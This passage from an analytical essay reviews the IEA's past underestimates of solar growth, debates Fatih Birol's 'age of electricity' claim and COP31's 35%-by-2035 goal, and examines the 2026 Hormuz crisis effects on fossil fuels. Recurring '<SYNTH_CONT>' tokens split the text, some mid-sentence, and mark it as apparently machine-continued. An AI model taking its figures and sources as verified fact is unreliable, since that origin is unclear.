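The actual total is an estimate. IRENA's *Renewable energy highlights* (2026) puts renewables at 5,155 GW, or 49.5% of the world's capacity, which implies a total of about 10,400 GW. Replacing IRENA's solar figure with the IEA's higher count raises that to 10,800 GW. With IRENA's solar figure, the IEA's solar projection would still be 70% too low. The actual coal and gas capacities are the rounded estimates used earlier, which are good enough to show that those two projections were about right but too rough to give exact errors.

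Generation was much closer to the projection than capacity, because solar panels produce little electricity per gigawatt of capacity. Hydropower and nuclear plants also generated less than the IEA had projected, and coal plants generated roughly 6% more. Fulghum and colleagues report that renewables overtook coal in 2025. This happens around 2028 in the 2016 scenario, so having four times the projected solar capacity brought it forward by only about three years.

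### Demand in rich countries and nuclear power

The 7% error in generation combines an overestimate of growth in rich countries with an underestimate elsewhere. In the 2016 scenario, electricity consumption grows by about 470 TWh a year to 2025, including about 70 TWh in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Actual growth over the past decade was about 700 TWh a year, with only about 5% of it, or 35 TWh, in rich countries. The IEA therefore projected about twice as much growth as occurred in rich countries, and only about 60% of the growth that occurred elsewhere. The comparison is rough because the IEA's current group of rich countries differs slightly from the OECD.

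The nuclear error came mainly from outside the OECD, where the IEA expected capacity to rise from 83 GW in 2014 to 177 GW in 2025. That is a net increase of 94 GW, but only about 60 GW of reactors opened worldwide in the past decade.

Pielke (2025), in *Hits and Misses*, found that nuclear generation had also trailed every goal-based IEA climate scenario since 2010. He suggests that the agency may have been too early rather than wrong. The IEA's *Renewables and nuclear keep growing and setting records* gives some support to that view, forecasting that Chinese nuclear output will grow by nearly 6% a year through 2030.

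### Why the solar projections were too low

In the 2016 scenario, solar capacity grows by exactly 234 GW in each five-year period from 2020 to 2035, or about 47 GW a year. Companies had installed about 50 GW in 2015. The IEA was therefore projecting that the solar industry, after two decades of rapid growth, would stop growing almost immediately.

Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, made this pattern famous with a chart of successive Outlooks. Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest sales but projected that later sales would stay flat. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported the same problem in that year's Outlook.

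| Edition | Recent solar additions | Projected later additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 50 GW in 2015 | About 47 GW a year, 2020–2035 |
| 2018 | About 100 GW in 2018 | 90 GW a year by 2035 |
| 2025 | About 550 GW in 2024 | 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035, depending on the scenario |

The IEA also assumed that solar would stay expensive. According to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015), the Energy Watch Group, a German-led research network, found that developers were already paying the prices the IEA assumed for 2025 to 2040.

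A modeler who expects low sales of solar panels will also expect high prices, which then seem to justify the low sales forecast. If panels become 20% cheaper each time capacity doubles, growth from 176 GW in 2014 to the projected 715 GW would lower their price by 36%, while growth to 2,800 GW would lower it by 59%.

The IEA was also cautious about policy targets. Resilience's *IEA World Energy Outlook sees Radical Shifts, Despite Conservatism* reports that the agency's 2015 edition projected that China would reach its 2020 target of 220 GW of wind power two years late and its target of 420 GW of hydropower seven years late. China exceeded the wind target, with about 280 GW by the end of 2020, and missed the hydropower target by only about three years.

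### Studies of the errors

Gabriel Lopez and colleagues at LUT University in Finland did the most complete study of the Outlook's record, covering every edition from 1993 to 2022. They separated scenarios based on existing policy from those that work back from a goal, then compared both kinds with actual energy use, generation and capacity. In pv magazine, Lopez and two colleagues report that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar were far too low. Even the 2022 Net Zero Scenario has solar additions peaking at 657 GW a year in 2040, although the world already added 605 GW in 2025.

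An earlier study for the Energy Watch Group found a similar error. According to pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth* (2015), the IEA had projected 180 GW of solar capacity for 2024, a level the world reached in January 2015.

Anyone can check these comparisons against the old Outlooks, but the critics' own projections also warrant caution. The LUT researchers favor a fully renewable energy system, and their model has 63,400 GW of solar capacity in 2050, about four times the amount in the IEA's 2022 Net Zero Scenario.

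### The IEA's defense

As the IEA's director in 2016, Birol answered the critics in the foreword to that year's Outlook. He wrote that the projections might prove too conservative, and that he hoped they would, but that they were based on the policies governments had officially declared. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2020* makes the same argument in a list of frequently asked questions. It says that governments, such as China's after 2007, later adopted stronger policies, which increased solar sales and lowered costs.

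Policies adopted after publication explain part of the error in the older editions of the World Energy Outlook. *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), by Greenpeace's journalism unit Unearthed, reports that the 2002 to 2010 editions projected solar additions of 1 to 5 GW for 2015, but the actual figure was about 50 GW. Unearthed argues that governments' ambitions didn't rise tenfold between 2005 and 2010. But China went from having almost no solar market in 2005 to having the world's largest in 2015, and modelers could hardly have included Chinese subsidies that didn't exist yet.

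The defense is weaker for the 2016 Outlook, when China's solar policies were already in place. That Outlook also included a 450 Scenario, in which governments adopt policies strong enough to limit warming to about 2°C. The midpoint between the scenario's figures for 2020 and 2030 gives about 900 GW of solar capacity in 2025. In the IEA's model, much stronger climate policy therefore added only about 185 GW of solar by 2025, less than a tenth of the 2,085 GW error. The 450 Scenario projected 2,108 GW in 2040. By the IEA's count, the world passed that level in 2024 without adopting most of the scenario's policies.

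The test isn't perfect, because governments could have favored solar more than the 450 Scenario assumed. But solar kept growing even after some governments reduced their support. In 2021, China ended national subsidies for new large solar farms, although their owners could still get a guaranteed price. China installed about 55 GW of solar that year and 277 GW in 2024.

Research companies that were free to make their own assumptions about future policy also underestimated solar. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to level off at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. About 550 GW was installed in 2024. BloombergNEF, another research company, also forecast too little. The IEA's reliance on declared policies therefore can't fully explain its low forecasts, and neither can a bias peculiar to the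 agency.

Mohn (2020) argues in *The gravity of status quo* that the Outlook favors fossil fuels, but he leaves the cause open. It could be professional caution, the difficulty of modeling rapid change in an industry whose plants last for decades, or the interests of the IEA's stakeholders. The failures of commercial forecasters make the first two explanations more likely, though they don't rule out the third.

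The IEA's shorter-term renewables reports are a harder test because the agency calls them forecasts, which are supposed to allow for change. It can't defend errors in them by saying that it only worked out the effects of existing policies. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years* found that the agency had raised its forecast for one five-year period by 76% between 2020 and 2022. In 2022, it expected 2,383 GW of renewable additions by the end of 2027. By the agency's later counts, additions reached roughly that total by the end of 2025. Unexpected policies probably explain some of these errors, especially Europe's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

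Policy therefore explains much of the error before 2010 but probably not most of it in 2016. Its exact share can't be measured, because subsidies increased sales, sales lowered costs, and lower costs persuaded more governments to support solar.

### What the IEA has changed

In the 2020 Outlook, the IEA lowered its assumptions about what solar developers pay for financing. Largely as a result, it estimated that solar electricity was 20% to 50% cheaper than it had thought a year earlier. The IEA still underestimated solar's growth. In the main scenario of the 2022 edition, solar capacity reached about 3,020 GW in 2030, a level the world has probably passed this year.

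Later editions have much more solar. In the 2016 scenario, solar generates 2,137 TWh in 2040, or 5% of the world's electricity. In the 2024 edition, it becomes the largest source of electricity by 2033 (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030*).

The IEA now revises its renewables forecasts down as well as up. In October 2025, RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy shifts* reported that the agency had cut its forecast of growth to 2030 from 5,500 to 4,600 GW. Most of that 900 GW drop reflects a change in the years covered, because the older figure included 2024, when companies added about 690 GW. The real cut was about 200 GW, or 4%. The IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* calls it a slight revision and attributes it mainly to policy changes.

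The 2025 Outlook's projection of flat solar additions is easier to defend than the earlier ones, because midday prices are now falling and curtailment is rising in several countries.

### What the record implies for 12,000 GW

The reconstruction of Birol's figure used here includes 6,500 GW of solar additions, an average of 650 GW a year. If annual additions instead grew by 10% a year from 605 GW in 2025, about as fast as they grew that year, solar additions would total 10,600 GW and the overall total would rise from 12,000 GW to about 16,100 GW. If solar additions fell to an average of 400 GW a year, the overall total would be 9,500 GW.

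From 2016 to 2025, companies added more than five times as much solar capacity as the IEA had projected. An error that large is implausible this time. Five times the projected 6,500 GW is 32,500 GW, which would generate about 37,000 TWh a year at a capacity factor of 13%. That is more electricity than the world now generates from all sources.

Extending past growth rates would also have produced a poor forecast. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) calculated that if solar energy kept growing at its average rate from 1983 to 2013, 42.5% a year, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. If capacity had grown that fast from the end of 2015, the world would have had more than 7,000 GW of solar in 2025, over two and a half times the actual amount. The IEA's projection was too low by a factor of about four, so the trend was only a little closer.

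Solar generated less than 1% of the world's electricity in 2014 and almost 9% in 2025, so it now faces limits that hardly mattered before. *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), from the American research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that wind and solar will probably need sustained policy support to keep growing as fast as they have. Solar is still more likely to exceed the IEA's projection than to fall short, because cheap panels and batteries can open markets that modelers overlook, as happened in Pakistan. But a long slowdown in China could make a shortfall the more likely outcome.

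Batteries are the part of the forecast most likely to be too low. In the 450 Scenario of 2016, the IEA put the economic limit for storage in the United States at around 30 GW in 2040. American companies had installed more than that in grid batteries alone by the end of 2025. The worldwide figure of 135 GW a year in the IEA's 2025 edition also looks low already.

Nuclear power is more likely to fall short, but even if no new reactors opened, the 12,000 GW total would shrink by only about 150 GW. Wind is harder to judge. The IEA underestimated it by 30% in 2016, but adding 1,650 GW over the next decade would require matching 2025's record additions every year, despite slow permits and the retreat from offshore wind in the United States.

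The IEA's demand forecast for rich countries could be too high. The agency expects their demand to grow by roughly 220 TWh a year through 2030, compared with 35 TWh a year over the past decade. If their demand grew at the old rate instead, the world would need about 1,850 TWh less in 2035. Nearly 1,200 GW of new capacity would generate that much at the average capacity factor of 18%. A complete return to the old rate is unlikely because data centers are already pushing up American demand. Faster growth in emerging economies, where the IEA's past projections were too low, could also offset lower demand in rich countries.

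## Whether this is an "age of electricity"

Electricity supplied 23% of the world's final energy in 2025. By that measure, the world hasn't entered an age of electricity, and Birol's claim that it has left the age of coal, oil and gas looks premature. His case is stronger by other measures, since electricity accounts for about half of the growth in final energy and, by a rough estimate, a third to two-fifths of useful energy.

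### How the claim grew

Birol's wording has become stronger each year. In October 2024, Dawn's *‘Age of Electricity’ coming as fossil fuels set to peak* (2024) quoted him as saying that the world had already been through an age of coal and an age of oil, and was "now moving at speed into the Age of Electricity". A year later, he said of that age, "It's clear today that it has already arrived," according to Argus Media's *Age of electricity has arrived* (2025). In November 2026, he told The Guardian that the world had left the age of coal, oil and gas behind.

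The last step is the biggest, because electricity can become more important while people burn as much fuel as before. The wording changed much more than electricity's share of final energy, which probably rose by only about one percentage point between 2024 and 2026.

The oil market changed far more. Birol told the French journal Le Grand Continent in October 2026 that crude oil cost $117 a barrel and diesel cost twice as much as before the war (Bloj, 2026, *Le nouvel ordre énergétique mondial*). Prices like these give people a reason to switch to electricity, but most still own the cars and boilers they had before the crisis.

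### Electricity's share of final energy

The IEA put electricity's share of final energy at 21% in the 2025 Outlook. The share is 23% in the 2026 edition, according to *COP31* (Das, 2026). It can't have risen by two percentage points in a year. Electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025 while total energy demand grew by about 1.3%, which would raise a share of 21% to about 21.4%. Rounding could account for another half a percentage point.

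The rest of the difference probably comes from how the IEA counts final energy. Chemical companies use oil and gas as raw materials for plastics and fertilizer, and statisticians can include or exclude those fuels. The world's final consumption was about 470 exajoules (EJ) in 2025, according to IEA figures quoted by van der Leun (2026) in *Useful energy demand (IEA)*. One exajoule is 278 TWh, so the 28,600 TWh of electricity the world used comes to 103 EJ, or 22% of the total. Excluding roughly 40 EJ of raw materials would raise the share to 24%.

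Neither result is exactly 21% or 23%, so this explanation is tentative, and the IEA may also have revised its data. But 22% to 24% is a reasonable range for 2025. Other organizations' figures varied too. In May 2026, IRENA used 23% for "today", according to Electric Energy Online (2026). A few weeks later, a press release from the COP31 Presidency (2026) gave the figure as "just over 20%".

Oil products supply a little under 40% of final energy, so electricity is in second place. Argus Media reports, from IEA data, that electricity's share rose by only 0.2 percentage points a year between 1990 and 2023. At that pace it would take 60 years to go from 23% to 35%. Very few countries get more than 30% of their energy as electricity, according to the renewable energy network REN21.

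### Two cars on the same road

Final energy understates how much useful work electricity does. Over 13,000 km a year, the typical electric car described earlier takes 2,600 kWh from the grid. The gasoline car from the earlier oil calculation burns 910 liters over the same distance, containing about 8,100 kWh. Van der Leun notes that an electric motor can be 90% efficient, compared with about 25% for a gasoline engine.

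| One year of driving | Electric car (kWh) | Gasoline car (kWh) | Electric car's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful energy, at the wheels | 2,100 | 2,100 | 50% |
| Final energy | 2,600 | 8,100 | 24% |
| Primary energy, if the electricity comes from coal | about 7,600 | about 9,000 | 46% |
| Primary energy, if the electricity comes from solar panels | about 2,800 | about 9,000 | 24% |

Half of the driving is electric, but electricity makes up only 24% of the final energy, almost the same as its share worldwide. If the second neighbor also buys an electric car, the two neighbors' electricity use will rise from 2,600 kWh to 5,200 kWh, while their total final energy use will fall from 10,700 kWh to 5,200 kWh. Electricity's share therefore rises both because people use more electricity and because they use less energy overall.

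The rows for primary energy include refining losses for the gasoline and line losses for the electricity. An electric car running on coal power needs almost as much primary energy as the gasoline car. It saves a large amount of primary energy only when its electricity comes from solar, wind or hydropower.

### Useful energy and primary energy

The IEA estimates that the 470 EJ of final energy in 2025 provided about 275 EJ of useful energy. Users' equipment lost the other 195 EJ, much of it as heat through exhaust pipes and chimneys.

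Figures used earlier suggest that electricity provided roughly 33% to 42% of the world's 275 EJ of useful energy. Air conditioners used about 10 EJ of electricity and, at three units of cooling per unit of electricity, provided about 31 EJ of cooling. The remaining 93 EJ of electricity went to motors, heaters, lights, computers and everything else. If that equipment turned 65% to 90% of its electricity into useful energy, it provided another 60 to 83 EJ, for a total of 91 to 114 EJ.

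That is a much better result for Birol than 23%, though almost a third of it is cooling. But useful energy is harder to check than final energy, because a power company can meter the electricity it delivers, but nobody meters the motion that reaches a car's wheels. The IEA calculates useful energy with a model that covers more than 200 technologies, so the result depends on the assumed efficiency of each one. Van der Leun also points out that all the energy that moves a heavy electric SUV counts as useful, although an electric bicycle could take the same person on the same short trip with a fraction of the electricity. Similarly, heat counts as useful when a radiator delivers it to a room, even if it soon escapes through a badly insulated wall.

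Electricity's share of primary energy is a poor test because there are two reasonable ways to calculate it. The world used 670 EJ of primary energy in 2025 and generated about 114 EJ of electricity, so electricity's share by output was 17%. But power plants consumed roughly 240 EJ of primary energy to generate it, just over a third of the total. Most of the difference is waste heat from coal, gas and nuclear plants.

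The second share could fall even as electricity use grows. The IEA counts the primary energy of coal plants as the energy in their coal, but that of solar farms as the electricity they produce. Generating 1,000 TWh therefore counts as about 9.7 EJ of primary energy if it comes from coal, but 3.6 EJ if it comes from sunlight. If solar farms replaced coal plants everywhere, power plants would account for a smaller share of the world's primary energy even if people used more electricity.

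### Growth in demand

Electricity does best when the measure is growth. Its share of the growth in energy use depends on how large it already is and how much faster it is growing than the total:

share of growth = electricity's share × (growth rate of electricity ÷ growth rate of all energy)

In 2025, electricity demand grew about 2.3 times as fast as total energy demand. Electricity has a 22% share, so it accounted for about half of the growth. This is approximate because the growth rate for total demand is based on primary energy.

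Published comparisons of growth in electricity demand and overall energy demand differ because they cover different periods. Electricity demand has grown nearly twice as fast in recent years, according to the IEA's September 2026 report on electrification, as cited in *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035* (Das, 2026). Energymagz reports that the agency expects it to grow at least 2.5 times as fast in the years to 2030, while Birol gives a figure of three times.

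Even if electricity use grows three times as fast as total energy use, the direct use of fuels doesn't shrink, because electricity accounts for only about two-thirds of the growth and other forms of energy make up the rest. With a share of 22%, electricity would have to grow about 4.5 times as fast as the total (1 ÷ 0.22) before everything else stopped growing. In the 2025 Outlook, it grows that fast only under stated policies, where the world's non-electric energy use falls by about 1% in a decade.

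According to Birol, electricity demand rose by about 3% in 2026 while total energy demand stayed flat. If final energy use was also flat, people and companies used about 3 EJ less of other energy, mostly fuel. Some bought electric cars, but others drove less because fuel was scarce or expensive, and they may drive more again when prices fall. One year of crisis is therefore weak evidence of a lasting switch to electricity.

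### Economic output

The IEA's September report also says that electricity powers activities that generate nearly half of the world's economic output. One-fifth of the growth in manufacturers' revenue since 2020 came from industries related to electrification. About half of that revenue went to companies based in Europe, Japan, South Korea and North America, and most of the rest to Chinese companies.

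The figure for economic output is the hardest to interpret, because most businesses need more than one kind of energy. A supermarket can't open without electricity for its lights, refrigerators and payment system, but its food arrives in diesel trucks. An economist could count the store's sales as dependent on electricity, on oil, or on both. If such sales are counted under both, the shares for all energy sources could add up to far more than 100%, and oil's share might also reach half.

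But the measure reflects electricity's economic importance better than final energy does. A bank uses little energy compared with a cement works and may produce much more economic value, and almost all of the bank's energy is electricity. As economies shift toward services and software, a power failure can do more damage than electricity's 23% share of final energy suggests.

Many people are barely part of an age of electricity. About 730 million still have no electricity, according to the same report. The average person in sub-Saharan Africa uses about 200 kWh a year, less than one refrigerator uses, compared with around 7,000 kWh in rich countries and China.

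### The critics' case

Fossil fuels still supply about three-quarters of the world's final energy. Coal, oil and gas that people burn directly make up roughly 65%, and fossil fuel plants add another 13 percentage points by generating about 58% of the world's electricity. The IEA reported that coal, oil and gas consumption all reached record highs in 2024, and that coal use had grown 50% faster than gas use since 2019, mainly because of China.

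The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues in *More and More and More* (2024) that this is the normal pattern. He says new energy sources have been added to old ones instead of replacing them, and have often increased demand for the old ones. British coal mines in the early 1900s, for example, used more timber to prop up their tunnels than the whole country had burned as firewood in the mid-1700s. The oil industry also increased demand for coal, because it needed steel for its wells, pipelines and tankers, and steelmakers needed coal.

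Fressoz's argument directly challenges Birol's sequence of ages. Even if the "age of coal" ended, people did not go on to use less coal. Oil overtook coal as the world's largest energy source in the 1960s, yet the world now burns nearly three times as much coal as it did then.

Also, unlike coal and oil, electricity isn't a source of energy. Someone has to generate it, often from coal or gas, so an age of electricity and an age of coal can happen at the same time. China is the best example. It is one of the most electrified large economies, it builds more solar farms than the rest of the world combined, and it burns more than half the world's coal.

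The Hormuz crisis made electric cars and solar panels more attractive, but concern about energy security is also prolonging the use of coal in some countries, according to *Is the Energy Crisis Accelerating the Clean Energy Transition?* (Boshell, 2026). The IEA reported that power companies in several Asian and European countries switched from gas to coal when gas prices jumped.

### The replies to it

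The first reply is that electricity doesn't have to supply as much energy as the fuels it replaces. Fuels and other non-electric sources supply about 367 EJ of final energy, but by the estimate above only about 160 to 185 EJ of that becomes useful energy. Some of those fuels will still be hard to replace, particularly in aviation, shipping, steel and chemicals.

This answers the objection that three-quarters is too much to replace, but it doesn't show that replacement is happening, for which there is some evidence. According to the IEA, solar power provided over a quarter of the growth in the world's energy demand in 2025, more than any other source, and growth in renewables reduced the amount of coal that Chinese power plants burned. But American power plants burned more coal that year because gas was expensive, and world coal demand still grew, though more slowly. *After the COP31 Collapse,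 the ETC Pins Hopes on Coalitions* (Shales, 2026) cites an estimate by the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of companies and research groups, that renewables supplied 99% of the growth in electricity generation in 2025. On that estimate, fossil fuel plants generated about as much as the year before.

Ember's second reply, in *The Age of Power* (2026), is that two technological revolutions are reinforcing each other, one in electric equipment and one in computing. Both depend on chips, batteries, power electronics, motors and sensors, whose costs have fallen by 99%. Ember estimates that using electric equipment and computing together could cut the cost of transport and household energy by 70% to 80%. It also calculates that 97% of people live in countries where solar and wind potential is more than ten times current electricity demand.

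The second reply differs from Fressoz's argument mainly in its evidence. Fressoz looks at total consumption of coal, oil and wood, while Ember looks at what is getting cheaper and growing fastest. Ember's *Ignore the fossil noise, the electrotech revolution is happening* (2025) considers even the Stated Policies Scenario too slow to reflect how quickly people adopt new technology. The IEA's record on solar power gives that criticism some support. But a technology's potential can exceed what it actually produces, and cheap solar panels alone don't close coal plants. Dave Jones, also of Ember, told reporters in 2024 that the world was "not yet transitioning away from fossil fuels", according to Dawn.

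Individual countries have replaced old fuels rather than just adding new ones. Britain closed its last coal-fired power plant in September 2024, after more than 140 years of generating electricity from coal. Fressoz could answer that Britain now imports many goods that other countries make with coal, so the world total is what matters. The world total still supports his view. The evidence through 2025 supports Birol's earlier claim that electricity is becoming central to the energy system, but not his later one that the world has left fossil fuels behind.

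### Where "35 by 35" came from

Governments in Antalya debated a goal for electricity to supply 35% of final energy by 2035, which matches IEA and IRENA scenarios designed to limit warming to 1.5°C. Argus Media reports that the goal is based on analysis by both agencies. IRENA proposed it publicly in May 2026, according to pv magazine's *IRENA proposes global electrification target of 35% by 2035* (2026). On June 9, the Turkish presidency of COP31 launched it as its own target and commissioned the IEA to work out how countries could reach it.

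Murat Kurum, the summit's Turkish president, told Evans that the target reflected the evidence and wasn't a political choice (*COP31 president says electrification is ‘surest way to protect citizens’*, 2026). That is only partly true. A model can calculate how much electrification is consistent with 1.5°C, but choosing 1.5°C and choosing to measure electricity's share are political decisions.

The IEA's September report found that countries could reach about 33% with technologies that are already cost-effective. The 2026 Outlook shows how far that is from what governments have planned:

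| Scenario | Electricity's share in 2035 | Average rise from 23% in 2025 (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | 28% | 0.5 |
| Stated Policies | 29% | 0.6 |
| Net Zero | 35% | 1.2 |

Even current policies would more than double the average pace since 1990. The Net Zero Scenario needs six times that pace.

Most of the gap between 29% and 35% comes from using less fuel. In the 2025 Outlook, electricity demand grows by about 40% to 2035 under stated policies and by more than 50% in the Net Zero Scenario. If demand grows by 50% and electricity's share of final energy rises from 23% to 35%, the world's total final energy use has to stay about level (23% × 1.5 ÷ 35% ≈ 0.99 of today's). Under stated policies, the total rises by about 11%, and with that growth, 50% more electricity would raise the share to only 31%.

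Even so, generating another 10% of today's consumption, about 2,900 TWh a year, would take roughly 1,800 GW of new capacity at the 18% average capacity factor estimated earlier. That would raise the 12,000 GW forecast to nearly 14,000 GW.

### The cost and the household bills

Das reports that reaching 35% would take around $800 billion a year of investment in electrification. That is nearly three times recent levels, which means recent spending must be a little under $300 billion a year. The world already spends about $550 billion a year on grids alone, so Das's figures probably cover equipment that uses electricity, such as electric cars, heat pumps and industrial heaters, but not the power plants or lines that supply it.

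The IEA projects that the average household's energy bills would fall in the Net Zero Scenario:

| Average household spending a year | 2025 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil products | $660 | $380 |
| Natural gas | $140 | $105 |
| Electricity | $440 | $635 |
| **Total** | **$1,240** | **$1,120** |

Electricity's share of household energy spending would rise from 35% to 57% by 2035, so by that measure, at least, it would be an "age of electricity".

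The figures work out to a fall of almost 10%, but Das gives the worldwide fall as about 5% and uses "almost 10 per cent" only for countries that import oil and liquefied natural gas. Perhaps the dollar amounts apply to the importing countries, or the worldwide figure includes other costs. Either way, the saving is small, between $60 and $120 a year for an average household. It wouldn't go far toward the price of an electric car or a heat pump, and a family that can't afford either would save less. The stronger argument for the switch is that a household that uses less oil and gas suffers less when a war doubles the price of those fuels.

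### Why COP31 didn't adopt the goal

Decisions at UN climate summits require consensus, so a few countries can block any of them. COP31 ran almost two days late and ended on November 22 without agreement on its main political text. Shales reports that this hadn't happened since Copenhagen in 2009.

The dispute was over fossil fuels, not electrification. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters blocked any mention of a transition away from coal, oil and gas, Friedman reported. The final draft named none of the three. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands rejected it for that reason, and the electrification goal failed along with the rest of the text. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, said that oil exporters had turned down every compromise the EU offered. Haitham Al Ghais, the head of OPEC, denied that oil exporters had paralyzed the talks.

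Another dispute was over the word "clean". When the Turkish presidency launched the target in June, its press release described a shift to "clean electricity". The pledge that countries were later asked to support doesn't specify where the electricity should come from. *COP31* (2026), by the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels, objects that the pledge also doesn't require countries to replace any fossil fuels, a concern that more than 120 organizations had raised. Jules Kortenhorst, co-chair of the Energy Transitions Commission, told Shales that more countries might have supported the pledge if it had said "clean electrification".

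The climate impact of electricity depends heavily on its source. If the electric car in the example ran entirely on coal power, generating its electricity would release about 2.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The gasoline car releases about 2.1 tonnes from its exhaust, or about 2.5 tonnes including oil production and refining. The electric car's emissions would be around 1.1 tonnes with electricity from an efficient gas plant and close to zero with solar power. Electricity from any of these sources would count equally toward the 35%.

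India didn't endorse the pledge. Das reports that it stressed climate equity and financial support. India uses roughly 1,200 kWh of electricity per person, about a sixth of the average in rich countries and China, and developers in poorer countries generally pay much more to borrow. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, had presented the goal as suiting every country, from German industry to African households that cook with wood. India's objection is more about who pays than about whether the goal suits it. Its electricity demand is growing faster than that of any other large economy, regardless of the pledge.

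### How much the pledge is worth without the summit

Countries can still support the goal voluntarily. Birol told Friedman that about 80 had endorsed it informally, while Beyond Fossil Fuels counted 90 as of November 18, including all 27 EU members. There is no official list, and the IEA couldn't give Friedman one. According to the UN, the supporters account for about half of the world economy.

Birol also said that the combined commitments of rich and developing countries would bring electricity's share to 32.2% in the coming decade if governments carried them out, a figure he called "very close" to 35%. Shales cites an IEA estimate of over 33% if countries implement the pledge. Nobody outside the agency can check either number without a list of the commitments.

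Birol's 32.2% is higher than the 29% in the Stated Policies Scenario mostly because of the gap between what has been promised and existing policies. From 23%, existing policies would take the world halfway to 35%, and keeping every promise would take it about three-quarters of the way.

Birol argued that a formal decision would have given electrification "additional impetus" but that markets were already moving that way. He is probably right that the lost decision matters little. In 2023 governments formally agreed to triple renewable capacity by 2030, and the IEA still expects them to miss that goal. A decision in Antalya wouldn't have obliged any country to install heat pumps or build power lines. The 25 countries that have announced new electrification policies since February 2026 did so without a formal decision, during a fuel crisis that gave them a more immediate reason.

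## The outlook for coal, oil and gas

The world can build 12,000 GW of power capacity and still burn about as much coal, oil and gas as it does now. In the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, which best matches Birol's figure, oil demand in 2035 is close to today's level, gas demand is higher and coal demand is lower. Fossil fuel use falls much further only if the new electricity replaces fuel that people already burn instead of mostly meeting new demand.

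The war in Iran gave importing countries a strong reason to make that switch. Its first effects were mixed, though, because consumers used less gas while power companies burned more coal.

### The Hormuz crisis

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before the war, tankers carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day (mb/d) through it, roughly a fifth of the world's supply. Ships also carried about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled until it becomes liquid. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can send some oil by pipeline to ports outside the strait, but Qatar, the Gulf's main LNG exporter, has no other route.

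Shipping traffic had collapsed by early March 2026. The United States and Iran reached an interim peace agreement in June, and LNG shipments began to recover, but the IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026) described them as still well below normal. The fighting had also damaged LNG export plants, which take much longer to restore than shipping. The disruption was still continuing in November, more than eight months after it began.

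By then the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil supply and 60 billion cubic meters (bcm) of gas, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. Over about 260 days, the oil loss averages nearly 11 million barrels a day, just over half the strait's normal traffic and about a tenth of world oil use. The gas loss equals roughly half a year of the Gulf's normal LNG exports.

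The oil market had some surplus when the war began. In late 2025 the IEA expected supply to grow by 3.1 mb/d that year and 2.5 mb/d in 2026, and demand to grow by less than 0.8 mb/d in each, according to IntelliNews' *The Age of Electricity is here*. Traders were already storing more and more oil on ships. That surplus might have covered a third of the loss, but some of the extra oil would have come from the Gulf. In October, crude cost $117 a barrel, nearly twice its price at the end of 2025.

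New LNG plants, particularly in North America, replaced part of the lost gas, but prices in Europe and Asia still rose to their highest since the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023. In July the IEA forecast that world gas consumption would fall in 2026, for the third time in seven years (Bulbulia, *Natural gas demand set for contraction this year*, 2026). European storage is also low, and the IEA warns in *Low storage buffers in Europe could prolong global gas market tightness* (2026) that supplies could stay tight well into 2027.

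Expensive gas raised the price of electricity where gas plants often set it. Average wholesale prices in the second quarter were more than 30% higher than a year earlier in the European Union and Japan, the IEA reports. They rose by less than 10% in India, which generates little electricity from LNG, and hardly changed in the United States. American producers can't export much more gas until companies build more terminals, so a shortage in Asia has a limited effect on American prices.

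### Why power companies burned more coal

A power company that owns both gas and coal plants usually runs the ones with the lower running costs first. Suppose its gas plants turn 50% of their fuel's energy into electricity and its coal plants 38%. Suppose also that coal costs $120 a tonne and that the company pays $80 for each tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) it emits, as it might in Europe. Gas prices are in dollars per million British thermal units (MMBtu), the usual trading unit.

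| Cost per megawatt-hour | Gas plant, gas at $10 per MMBtu | Gas plant, gas at $18 per MMBtu | Coal plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | $68 | $123 | $45 |
| CO2 | $32 | $32 | $72 |
| **Total** | **$100** | **$155** | **$117** |

A power company with a gas plant and a coal plant might run the gas plant first when gas costs $10, but switch to running the coal plant first when gas rises to $18. These prices are invented, but the switch explains why a gas shortage can increase coal use even in countries that tax carbon. The size of the increase depends on how many spare coal plants a country has. Britain has none left, so British companies can't make this switch.

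The IEA's mid-year update forecasts that gas plants worldwide will generate about as much electricity in 2026 as in 2025. That would be only the third year in the past ten without significant growth. The agency expects expensive gas to support coal-fired generation this year, and gas-fired generation to recover in 2027.

### Coal

People burn nearly 9 billion tonnes of coal a year, about two-thirds of it in power plants. Most of the rest goes to steel, cement and chemical plants. Japan Beyond Coal's *IEA’s Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) reports that the IEA expects demand to rise 1.2% this year to a record, and possibly again in 2027 if the strait remains closed.

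The crisis has therefore probably delayed coal's peak. In December 2025 the IEA expected coal demand to peak in 2025 or 2026 and fall to about 3% below its 2024 level by 2030. After the new Outlook came out, Industrial Info Resources reported that demand would peak before 2030 and decline gradually to 2035, but it didn't specify the scenario. How quickly demand falls after the peak matters more than a delay of a year or two.

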